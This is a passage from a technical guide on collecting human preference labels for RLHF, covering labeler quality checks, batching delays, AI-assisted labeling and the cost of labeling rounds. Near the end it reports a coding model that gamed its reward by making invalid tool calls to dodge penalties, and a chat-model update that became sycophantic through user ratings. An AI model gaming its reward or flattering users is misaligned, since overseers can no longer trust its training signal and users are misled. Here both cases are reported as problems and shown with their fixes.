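Even after four days, the team misjudges about one guesser in eight and one good labeler in ten. By then, the labeler has answered 400 comparisons, including the 20 test items. A team with weekly batches can drop all 400 before training, whereas a pipeline that updates every hour has already used nearly all of the 380 real comparisons. The team can refit the reward model without those answers, but the policy has already trained on scores the answers influenced.

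At this rate, the team can't judge a labeler reliably within a weekly batch. To fit 75 test items into a five-day week, it would have to make them 15% of all comparisons. It could use fewer test items overall by testing new labelers heavily and proven ones lightly. Scale AI's system similarly adjusted the share of test items according to confidence in each labeler.

Removing guessers is worth the lost labels. Suppose a team collects answers to 10,000 questions, each with two equally likely answers, and 10% of the responses are guesses while the rest are right 75% of the time. If the team can't tell which responses are guesses, the whole set contains about 1,510 bits of information. If it removes the guesses, the remaining 9,000 responses contain about 1,700 bits.

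### Errors shared by a whole batch

Test items and repeated labels work best for catching errors that differ from person to person. They work less well for errors that affect everyone labeling at the same time, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions or a screen that cuts off the end of long responses.

Suppose conditions in a given week typically shift labelers' preference for longer responses by 5 percentage points, up or down. If a team collects 10,000 labels that week, random sampling error is about half a point, but its estimate of how often people prefer the longer response will typically be off by 5 points, and collecting more labels that week won't reduce that error. If the team instead collects 1,000 labels a week for ten weeks, and each week's shift is independent of the others, the typical error falls to about 1.6 points.

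Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could cause such errors by pushing many labelers' choices in the same direction. They propose audits to test this. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare responses.

Shifts between batches have been measured for other kinds of labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two people marked examples as annoying or not. One marked 5.6% of recent examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. That person's rate stayed flat within each batch. The other person's rate was stable after the first fifth of the work.

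Comparisons partly protect against changes in a labeler's strictness, because a labeler who becomes stricter is stricter with both responses. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy's responses. Comparisons don't protect against changes in taste, such as growing impatience with long answers.

Agreement between labelers can't reveal an error they share. On Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another on the best of four summaries 46% of the time, but with the researchers only 38% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time. The gap between 46% and 38% could be chance, but it would also be expected if many labelers used the same shortcut, such as looking for copied sentences.

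Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the same batch doesn't reveal the error either, because the test labels contain it too. A better check is to have labelers repeat some comparisons from the previous batch. If they preferred the longer response in 60% of 400 comparisons last month and in 70% of the same comparisons now, the labelers or the instructions have changed, since the responses haven't.

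### Labelers who drift

A labeler's accuracy can change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each labeled 200 images in a row, with 10 attention checks mixed in. It selects three whose accuracy clearly changed. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got much worse, and passed only six of the ten checks. The other two drifted even though they did well enough on the checks. One of them passed eight but became less accurate in the second half, then partly recovered.

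A few test items may catch an annotator who has stopped paying attention but miss a moderate decline in label quality. Shuffling the comparisons at least spreads the resulting errors across all kinds of comparison instead of concentrating them in one.

Over about ten weeks, three students in Abdulmumin and colleagues' project labeled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by a kappa score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what random choices would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The score for the whole project was 0.76, which conventionally counts as excellent, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed the decline. Checking after each batch would have revealed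 the sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, at the fifth batch.

Harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline, since tweet length made almost no difference to agreement. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Agreement was also much lower on tweets the three had labeled more than a day apart (0.65) than on those they had all labeled within a minute of each other (0.98). But the students spread their work out most in the later batches, around university deadlines, so tiredness or other work could also explain the lower agreement.

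The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but this was a poor warning of falling label quality because they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. In comparisons, a fast answer may even be a good sign. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that people often answer faster when their preference is stronger, so discarding every fast answer would remove many of the clearest ones. Response times are comparable only within one person's work or a similar setting. They used the link between speed and preference strength to train reward models on simulated choices and response times, and matched the accuracy of the standard method with 61% to 83% as much data.

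The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits against drift. The break between batches is a natural time for both.

### When some labelers work faster than others

If labelers can take as many comparisons as they like, the fastest ones supply the most labels. For example, if one labeler in five uses a shortcut and works three times as fast as the others, that fifth supplies 43% of the labels. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that labelers who mainly checked for copying could work quickly, so this imbalance may have made their problem worse. Limiting how many comparisons each person can answer in a batch would prevent the imbalance, but the batch would take longer.

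Labeling rates also vary over time, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. A team that waits for all the answers before closing a batch can control what the batch contains, while in a continuous system the mix of labels depends on who is working at the time.

The number of labels can also grow from one batch to the next, as it did in a large project at Meta.

### Fourteen weekly batches at Meta

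Meta trained Llama 2, an early family of open chat models, on 1,418,091 comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Labelers wrote a prompt, picked the better of two responses and rated the difference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The responses usually came from recent versions of the model.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example, including earlier conversation |
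|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because Meta kept adding labelers and experienced labelers worked faster. The last three batches contained 45% of all the comparisons, and the first seven only 20%. Having more of the data in late batches helps keep it close to the current policy, but an error in the instructions for a late batch would do much more damage than the same error in an early one.

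Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs with a negligible or uncertain difference rose sharply, and the share with a significant difference fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models, since it is hard to choose between two good responses. That probably explains much of the change, but Meta also asked labelers to write harder prompts as the project went on and deliberately collected longer conversations. New labelers may also have used the rating scale differently from experienced ones.

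### Why near-ties make good labelers look worse

Labels on near-ties are noisy even if labelers are just as careful as before. If one response leads by two points in the Bradley-Terry model, each labeler picks it 88% of the time, and two labelers agree 79% of the time. If it leads by half a point, each labeler picks it 62% of the time, and two labelers agree 53% of the time.

This fits the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people were less consistent on slight preferences than on strong ones. The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 clear preferences out of 821 judgments. A developer who applied the same rule to a late batch might have to discard most of it.

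More near-ties also lower a reward model's measured accuracy. Meta's helpfulness model correctly predicted 80.7% of choices when labelers rated one response "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for negligible differences. If these four groups made up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of an early batch, and 15%, 25%, 30% and 30% of a later one, overall accuracy would fall from about 68% to 64%, even though the model was just as accurate within each group.

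Near-ties can show the reward model which differences matter little. For example, if labelers split evenly between long and short responses, the model learns that length doesn't matter much. But near-ties between almost identical responses add little, so a team may need to pick more distinct pairs as the policy's responses become more alike.

A team can use easy comparisons to tell near-ties from careless labeling. The Bradley-Terry model predicts almost no errors when one response is much better, but an inattentive labeler still makes them. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that people answered at random 10% of the time. If the better response's reward is five points higher, it should win 99% of the time without random answers but only 94% with them. If agreement falls across a batch but holds steady on a fixed set of easy pairs, the responses have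 probably become closer in quality. If it falls on the easy pairs too, the labelers or the instructions need attention.

### Reward models trained batch by batch

CharacterFlywheel, Meta's more recent project to train chat characters, shows how much reward models can depend on the latest batch. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the comparisons collected up to that point, and tested every model on every batch. The table gives the models' accuracy on comparisons in which labelers read an existing conversation and judged the final responses.

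| Reward model trained on data through | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each time the team added a batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose by 12 to 17 points, while accuracy on earlier batches hardly changed. The September model scored 72.5% on its own batch, and training on three more batches raised this by less than two points. When labelers chatted with the characters themselves, the models did even worse on future batches, scoring 50% to 55%.

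Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. Training on new labels didn't make the models worse on old batches, which they credit to their consistent guidelines. If labelers' preferences had reversed, this training should have lowered accuracy on the old labels.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. Responses from different versions of the characters may be easy to tell apart, so a large reward model could learn that labelers preferred one style in September and another in December without the two sets of labels conflicting. Some of what it learned from each batch could then reflect temporary labeler habits. The low accuracy on future batches could come from these habits, new kinds of responses or changes in what users talked about, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

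A team can better estimate how well its reward model will judge the next policy's responses by testing it on each new batch before adding that batch to the training data. For the November model, this gives 61.9%, compared with 72.5% on its own latest batch. The test requires no labels beyond those the team already planned to buy.

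## Where labeling time goes and how to shorten it

A person can often judge a comparison in minutes, but a batch can take weeks because the team also has to find labelers, work through a queue, wait for the last answers, check them and update its models. A team can shorten most of these stages without rushing anyone. Replacing paid labelers with AI judges or product users shortens the wait much further, but the model then learns from a different kind of judgment.

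### The parts of a two-week wait

Reading and judging 10,000 comparisons at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Forty labelers who each work five hours a day could do that in five days, but the whole batch might take 14 days.

| Stage | Time | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and training labelers | 2 days | Keeping a standing pool |
| Queueing for a free labeler | Up to 5 days | More labelers or fewer comparisons |
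| Reading and judging | 6 minutes | Better tools, shorter responses |
| Waiting for the slowest labelers | 3 days | Giving unfinished comparisons to a second person |
| Review | 2 days | Checking answers as they arrive |
| Updating the models | 2 days | Automating the refit and its tests |

Reading takes up almost none of the time a comparison waits, but it determines how fast the queue moves. If labelers needed three minutes per comparison, they would clear the queue in two and a half days instead of five. Doubling the number of labelers would have the same effect without anyone having to read faster.

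*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a real project, Skywork AI's cleanup of public preference data. Each comparison took 10 seconds to 5 minutes, but the team of fewer than 20 annotators produced only 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Even at five minutes each, 3,000 comparisons take 250 hours, which seven people could do in a 40-hour week. The pace therefore probably depended more on how many hours the annotators had available than on how long each judgment took.

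### Why larger batches wait longer

A batch is complete only when its slowest answer arrives. Suppose labelers start on every comparison in a batch at once, and each answer has a 95% chance of arriving after one day and a 5% chance of taking a week because the labeler got busy.

| Batch size | Chance that at least one answer takes a week | Average wait for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.3 days |
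| 10 | 40% | 3.4 days |
| 64 | 96% | 6.8 days |

The typical answer is equally fast in all three cases, but a larger batch is more likely to contain a slow one.

The wait in this example can't exceed a week, but real delays often have no such limit. If delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of one day, a batch of n comparisons takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n days to finish. That is 2.9 days for 10 comparisons, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000. In any large batch, though, about 95% of the answers arrive within three days. A team could update its models then and add the remaining answers to the next batch.

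### How CLAMShell sped up a crowd

Haas, Wang and colleagues (2015) built CLAMShell, a system to reduce these waits on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They first examined about 60,000 earlier tasks in which workers labeled abstracts of medical papers. The median time for someone to accept a new task was 36 minutes. The median worker then averaged four minutes per task and the fastest 28.5 seconds, but the slowest tenth averaged more than an hour. Even workers who averaged about a minute sometimes took an hour or more. The slowest task in a batch could take up to 1,000 times as long as the median one.

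CLAMShell avoids the recruitment delay by keeping a pool of workers on paid standby. In live tests, Haas and colleagues paid people 5 cents a minute to wait and 2 cents for each item they labeled.

The system assigns some tasks to more than one worker to avoid waiting for the slowest, a technique Haas and colleagues call straggler mitigation. Once every task in a batch has a worker, anyone who becomes free gets a copy of an unfinished task. The system keeps the first answer, pays the other worker for the partial work, and moves them to a new task.

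In the 64-comparison example above, a team could send a copy of every comparison still unanswered after one day, which is about three copies on average. If each copy also has a 5% chance of taking a week, the chance that the batch takes a week falls from 96% to 15%. Otherwise, the batch finishes within two days.

In simulations based on the medical data, copying unfinished tasks at random worked as well as always copying the one that would take longest. Fast workers completed nearly all the tasks either way.

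In live tests, 15 workers sorted photos of birds and airplanes. Duplicate assignments made batches 2.5 to 5 times faster, at up to about twice the cost. The standard deviation of task times fell by a factor of 5 to 10, which made it much easier to predict when a batch would finish. Haas and colleagues recommend 0.75 to 1 worker per task. With many more workers per task, people often lost a task before finishing it, which frustrated them.

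### Replacing slow workers

CLAMShell also removes workers who are significantly slower than a set threshold, and it recruits replacements in the background. If a fraction q of recruits are slow, the pool's average time per task after n rounds of replacement is

(1 − q^(n+1)) × fast workers' average + q^(n+1) × slow workers' average

Suppose half of all recruits average two minutes and the other half ten. The pool's average starts at six minutes and falls to 4, 3 and 2.5 minutes after one, two and three rounds.

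In simulation, replacement nearly halved batch times within 15 to 20 batches. The gains with live workers were less consistent, probably in part because people don't always work at the same speed. When workers labeled handwritten digits, replacement made no significant difference to tasks with one digit, but it made tasks with five digits 1.3 times faster and those with ten 1.8 times faster. It also lowered the cost of these longer tasks by 7% to 16%, because the pool spent less time on paid standby. A threshold of eight seconds per digit worked best. At two or four seconds, the system removed good workers too.

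Duplicate assignments at first made slow workers harder to identify. The system interrupted these workers' longest tasks, so their remaining records made them look fast, and the number of workers replaced per batch fell from about 30 to fewer than 5. Haas and colleagues corrected this by estimating how long the interrupted tasks would have taken. If a worker finishes four of ten tasks and faster workers average two minutes per task, the estimate for each interrupted task is 2 × 10/4 = 5 minutes, ignoring a small smoothing term.

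### Keeping everyone busy during active selection

Active selection can make labeling slower even though it needs fewer labels. If a learner picks ten informative items at a time for 100 workers, 90 workers have nothing to do.

When active learning chooses k items for p workers, CLAMShell gives the remaining p − k workers random items and trains on all the answers. Haas and colleagues found that making half the items random worked well on several datasets. The system also refits its model continually and chooses each new batch with the latest finished version, so workers don't wait for an update.

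The table shows how much sooner the mixture reached a target accuracy with live workers.

| Task | Target accuracy | Compared with active selection alone | Compared with random selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and airplanes | 85% | 1.2 times faster | 1.6 times faster |
| Handwritten digits | 70% | 1.7 times faster | 1.2 times faster |

With all its methods combined, CLAMShell collected 500 labels about seven times as fast as a typical setup that sent out every task at once. The standard deviation of labeling times fell from 475 seconds to 3.1 seconds. Training a model to 75% accuracy took a fifth to a quarter of the time. These timings start when the first task reaches the standby pool, so they exclude the time spent recruiting the pool.

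### What carries over to expert comparisons

The workers in Haas and colleagues' study labeled simple images in seconds, and each image had a correct label. An expert comparing two long answers about tax law may need half an hour and may reasonably disagree with another expert.

The mixture of active and random selection should carry over best, because it keeps experts busy without rushing them or repeating their work. The random comparisons can also serve as the team's test set. Choosing the next batch with the latest finished model should carry over too, if the model isn't too out of date.

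Assigning a comparison to a second labeler helps when the first is late because they are busy. It helps much less when the comparison is hard, since a second expert will also need a long time. Keeping only the first answer would favor labelers who don't check facts. A team could instead start training with the first answer and add the second when it arrives, which would also let it measure how much the two labelers disagree.

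Replacing slow workers is riskier with experts, because the slowest may be the most careful. Haas and colleagues suggest judging workers on a weighted average of speed and quality. Keeping experts on paid standby is also expensive. An expert who earns $60 an hour would cost $480 for an eight-hour day of waiting, so it makes more sense to give experts other work between batches, such as reviewing earlier answers.

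AI tools can shorten the reading stage. For comparisons with a factual answer, Liu and colleagues at Skywork had language models check each response before an annotator saw it. The annotators still read the responses and made the final decision. Liu and colleagues write that the checks made labeling drastically more efficient, but they don't give a figure.

### Using AI labels for some or all comparisons

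AI judges remove the queue and the wait for slow labelers, so a learner can update after every small batch. The main risk is that the AI judges' preferences differ from people's.

The Skywork team relabeled comparisons that people had already verified and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Who relabeled the comparisons | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
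| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges guided by people and similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labelers had used AI tools themselves, which may favor the combined method. Newer AI judges would probably do better than these, at least on questions with checkable answers. But the team found that filtering public data with AI judges alone raised a reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model.

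A team can get much of the speed of AI labels by sending people only the comparisons that AI judges are likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this as follows:

1. A language model labels every comparison, and the team fits a reward model to those labels.
2. The team ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the team reverses it automatically. People judge the comparisons just above these in the ranking.
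4. The team refits the reward model to the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, then repeats the process.

People labeled only 6% to 7% as many comparisons as in the fully human datasets, but policies trained on the resulting datasets did slightly better than those trained on all human labels. They beat a starting model 58% of the time on a dialogue task, compared with 56% for all human labels and 49% for AI labels alone. On Reddit summaries, the figures were 62%, 60% and 59%. An AI judged the outputs, so people might not have seen the same advantage.

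If a team would otherwise buy 60,000 human labels at 10,000 a week, having people label only 7% of the comparisons would cut labeling time from six weeks to about three days. The actual time saved would be smaller, because people would get mostly hard comparisons, which take longer to label. Xu and colleagues took their human answers from existing datasets, so they didn't measure waiting time. They found that spreading the human labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with using them all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, and they recommend about two batches.

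Other studies found that teams need more human labels. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method that predicts which mix of human and AI labels will produce the best reward model. On a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons, a mix with about 37% human labels beat human labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that AI can handle simple prompts, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for AI.

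*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts to label each item. It sets two uncertainty thresholds to keep the error rate below a chosen limit, and it reduced labeling costs by 79% on standard benchmarks. An error limit makes sense when each item has a correct label, but it is harder to define when people reasonably prefer different responses.

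Routing by uncertainty also misses cases where an AI judge is confident and wrong. If the judge always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and those comparisons may never reach a person. Xu and colleagues check for this by asking people about a sample of the apparently easy comparisons, less than 0.1% of the data. A sample that small can reveal a widespread problem but could easily miss a rare one.

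### Learning from users within hours

Collecting feedback from a product's users requires no recruitment or queue. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses this feedback to update its models several times a day.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests code as a programmer types and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0, so the model learns to suggest nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

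The company's Composer model does longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version as often as every five hours, including the time to run automated tests. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. In a test with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often after this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

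The short cycle keeps training data close to the current policy. Each Composer update still needs a large batch of feedback, drawn from billions of tokens of user interactions, because the feedback is so noisy. Only a product with many users can combine low latency with very large batches.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The team originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems. They expect feedback to slow as Composer takes on tasks that run for hours, because users will return less often.

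User approval can be a poor guide. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which probably contributed to the problem along with other changes. Small tests with users looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The problem was clear two days after the release finished, and restoring the old version took about another 24 hours. Developers who update a product every five hours have little time for expert testing, so they depend more on automated tests and on being able to reverse an update quickly.

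Such signals were of limited use for Meta's chat characters, which have millions of users. Nie and colleagues tried to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, react with an emoji or write a complaint, but these signals were noisy even after extensive filtering. The team used only two, continued conversation and thumbs-up reactions, and only to help select training examples. Paid labelers' comparisons took longer to collect but remained the main reward.

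### A robot that doesn't wait

The learner can also do useful work while it waits for answers. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that practices continuously while people on the internet look at pairs of pictures of its progress and say which situation is closer to the goal. The system fits a Bradley-Terry model to their answers.

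The comparisons determine only where the robot explores next. It picks an intermediate target that seems close to the goal and that it can probably reach. It learns its movements separately, by treating whatever position it reached as if that had been the target. A late or wrong answer may therefore send it to a less useful place, but it still learns how to get there.

A wheeled robot learned to cross a living room from 453 comparisons, which 40 people made over eight hours at about one a minute. A robot arm learned to push a bowl from 200 comparisons, which 22 people made in one hour. Both robots started with about ten human demonstrations.

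This design only partly applies to language models. A robot can learn to reach a position without feedback on whether anyone wants it there, but training a chatbot to write responses requires some judgment of which ones are good. Training can continue against the current reward model while new labels are being collected, but that risks overoptimisation.

### When speed is worth buying

Some ways of saving time, such as hiring more labelers or automating the refit, require only money or planning, but others change the labels. The Skywork team compared reward models trained on data that people had filtered with different amounts of help. The average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each comparison and could check the answers with search engines and AI tools. A team that skips such checks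 to save time could lose most of the benefit of human labels.

Suppose labelers choose the response people really prefer 75% of the time, and rushing them halves the time per comparison but lowers their accuracy to 65%. On evenly matched comparisons, each answer then provides about 0.07 bits of information instead of 0.19. The team needs nearly three times as many answers and about 40% more labeling time to get the same information. If accuracy fell only to 72%, rushing would save about a third of the time.

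Faster answers are worth paying for when they will change what the team does next. This happens when the team uses earlier answers to choose later comparisons, or when the policy is about to produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If the team has fixed all its questions and won't train until every answer is in, faster answers only let it finish sooner. Even a team that chooses comparisons adaptively gains little from faster answers if it is waiting for only a few hundred at a time.

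The team also has to speed up the right stage. In the 14-day example, paying labelers to finish in half the time would save two and a half days. Reviewing answers as they arrive could save nearly two days without changing how anyone judges a comparison.

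## What a round costs and how many to buy

An extra round of labeling is worth buying when the labels it saves would cost more than the round. In most of the examples below, which use invented prices, the cheapest plan has two to four rounds. The team also has to fit its rounds into a labeling company's schedule, which can fill up weeks ahead.

### How developers buy comparisons

Comparisons have no list price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe a market in which buyers and sellers negotiate each deal separately and keep most of them private. For newly commissioned data, the buyer typically pays the experts' hourly rate plus a charge for the platform's coordination and quality checks. Developers also publish little about how much data they use. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found no figure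 for the amount of human preference data behind Google's early Gemini models.

Lambert's *Preference Data* reports that labeling companies have a limited supply of skilled people and favor customers with large budgets or well-known names. For math and coding, a team has to reserve labelers weeks ahead. If its model is running late, the team can't always postpone the labeling, because the company has already planned where those people will work next.

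A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries that get larger over time. The first weeks are for calibration, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that buyers throw out much of the first batches. They hope to see the data improve their model by week four or five.

This goes badly if the training pipeline isn't ready. The team can't work out what the vendor should change, but the deliveries continue, so the team pays for comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. Much of the data may be stale by the time the team can use it. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never goes into developers' final models.

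Discarding labels raises the cost of each usable one. Suppose a team buys labels at $5 each in six equal deliveries and discards half the labels in the first two. It loses a sixth of its labels, so each usable one costs $6. If the first two deliveries made up only 15% of the total, each usable label would cost about $5.40.

An older estimate in Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, extrapolated from known contracts, puts the cost of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons at $6 million to $10 million, or roughly $4 to $7 each. Expert labels can cost far more. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimated that data labeling of all kinds cost about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as the computing used to train that year's leading models.

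### How often Meta has refreshed its data

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, in six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. For a version that could also interpret images, Meta made weekly updates to the pool of models that wrote the responses. A team with several recent models can therefore keep responses fairly fresh without completing a full round of training each week.

The batches for Meta's later chat characters were further apart. The four batches that Nie and colleagues used to compare reward models in late 2024 were 25, 31 and 41 days apart.

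A team that can't afford another labeling round can still get some of its benefit by updating the prompts it trains on. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with users, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much people used its characters and 1.6% higher on a measure of how many people used them.

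### A simple cost model

The cost of a project with M rounds is

total cost = price per label × labels needed with M rounds + M × (fixed cost of a round + cost of waiting)

The fixed cost covers preparing the batch, checking the answers, refitting the models and testing them. The cost of waiting covers idle staff and computers, or income lost because of a later release. If the team has other useful work, waiting may cost almost nothing.

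The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team needs 40,000 × (1 + 2/M) labels to reach a certain quality, where M is the number of rounds. It needs 120,000 labels if it buys them all in one round, and at least 40,000 however many rounds it uses. Each round has a fixed cost of $20,000 and adds two weeks of waiting at $15,000 a week, for a total of $50,000.

| Rounds | Labels needed | Total at $5 a label | Total at $10 a label |
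|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | $650,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| 3 | 66,700 | $483,000 | $817,000 |
| 4 | 60,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| 5 | 56,000 | $530,000 | $810,000 |
| 6 | 53,300 | $567,000 | $833,000 |

If a round costs $50,000 and a label costs $5, three rounds are cheapest. The third round saves 13,300 labels, worth about $67,000. A fourth would save only 6,700 more, worth $33,000, which is less than the round costs. At $10 a label, those 6,700 labels are worth $67,000, so the fourth round is worth buying too.

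More generally, if the team needs a × (1 + b/M) labels at a price of p each, and a round costs F in total, the best number of rounds is close to

√(p × a × b / F)

This gives 2.8 rounds at $5 a label and 4 at $10. Because of the square root, the price has to quadruple to double the number of rounds.

The least certain part of the model is how many labels an extra round saves, since nobody has measured this properly with human labelers. However, the best number of rounds doesn't depend much on it. Suppose that more rounds could eventually cut the labels needed from 200,000 to 20,000, a tenfold saving like the one in the DeepMind simulations. With the same kind of formula, 20,000 × (1 + 9/M), the best number of rounds at $5 a label is still only four.

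Being off by one round doesn't cost much either. At $5 a label, two or four rounds cost $17,000 more than three, while buying everything at once costs $167,000 more. Similarly, Haas and colleagues found in their labeling experiments that batch sizes between 10 and 40 made no significant difference to how fast the model learned.

*Minimum Cost Active Labeling* (Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan, 2020) presents an early version of this calculation, for labeling a whole image dataset as cheaply as possible. People label some of the images, a classifier trained on those labels handles the ones it is confident about, and people label the rest. On some datasets this cost a sixth as much as having people label everything. On the hardest dataset, the method estimated that training would cost too much and left nearly all the images to people.

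Their model also includes refitting from scratch, which takes more training as labels accumulate. With 60,000 labels, four equal batches require 2.5 times as much training as a single fit, and 16 batches require 8.5 times as much. Assuming that every round takes the same amount of training therefore underestimates the total for large numbers of rounds, unless the team updates its models incrementally.

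### Changing the assumptions

The table changes parts of the $5 example. These numbers are invented too.

| Situation | Best number of rounds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | $483,000 |
| Fixed cost falls to $5,000, waiting still costs $30,000 | 3 | $438,000 |
| Fixed cost falls to $5,000, waiting costs nothing | 9 | $289,000 |
| Experts at $100 a label, a tenth as many labels | 4 | $800,000 |
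| The same experts, but each round costs $100,000 | 3 | $967,000 |
| Deadline of 12 weeks | 2 | $500,000 |
| Minimum order of 25,000 labels per batch | 2 | $500,000 |

Incremental updates alone don't change the plan much. They lower the fixed overhead of a round, but the team still waits for labelers and reviewers. Nine rounds become worthwhile only when that delay also does little harm.

Expensive labels favor more rounds only if they raise the total spent on labels. A project that pays $100 per label but needs a tenth as many labels has the same best number of rounds as one that pays $10. Experts may be harder to book, which would make each round more expensive and reduce the best number of rounds.

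A team with a deadline has to consider time as well as money. If labelers produce 10,000 labels a week and every round adds two weeks, one round takes 14 weeks, two take 12, three take 12.7 and four take 14. The second round saves time because it reduces the number of labels needed by 40,000, or four weeks of work. A team with a 12-week deadline should therefore buy two rounds and accept the extra $17,000. If it has only ten weeks, it needs more labelers. Doubling the workforce would shorten three rounds to 9.3 weeks.

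A minimum order has a similar effect. Three equal batches would contain about 22,200 labels each, but with a minimum of 25,000 labels per batch, the team would have to buy 75,000 labels and spend $525,000. Two batches of 40,000 are well above the minimum. If the minimum applies to the whole contract, the team can divide its order into weekly deliveries, so it should ask the vendor which kind applies.

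AI labels remove most of the financial reason for extra rounds. According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, they are far cheaper than human labels, although frontier developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. At one cent per label, even unlimited rounds could save only $800 in this example, so a developer would need another reason to run them, such as keeping up with a changing policy.

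### When more labels can't replace a round

In the cost model, a team can always make up for a missing round by buying more labels. This assumption fails when the policy has to change a lot, because comparisons of early responses, however many, may not be enough to train it safely to the end.

Meta ran into this limit with version 12 of its chat characters. The reward model trained on user conversations preferred the new version's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time. For most successful versions, that figure was between 50% and 65%. But a reward model trained on internal conversations preferred the new version only 43.7% of the time. In the test with users, one engagement measure fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized the policy too far against one reward model. They now keep the win rate below 65% in each step and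 aim for about 60%.

A limit like this implies a minimum number of rounds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 0.41 points, and an 80% win rate is a lead of 1.39. A team that gains 0.41 points per round therefore needs four rounds to produce a model that beats the original 80% of the time. This is a rough guide because it assumes that people's preferences would produce the same win rates as the reward model's. In the $5 example, adding a fourth round to reach this minimum would cost just $17,000 more.

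### When to start small

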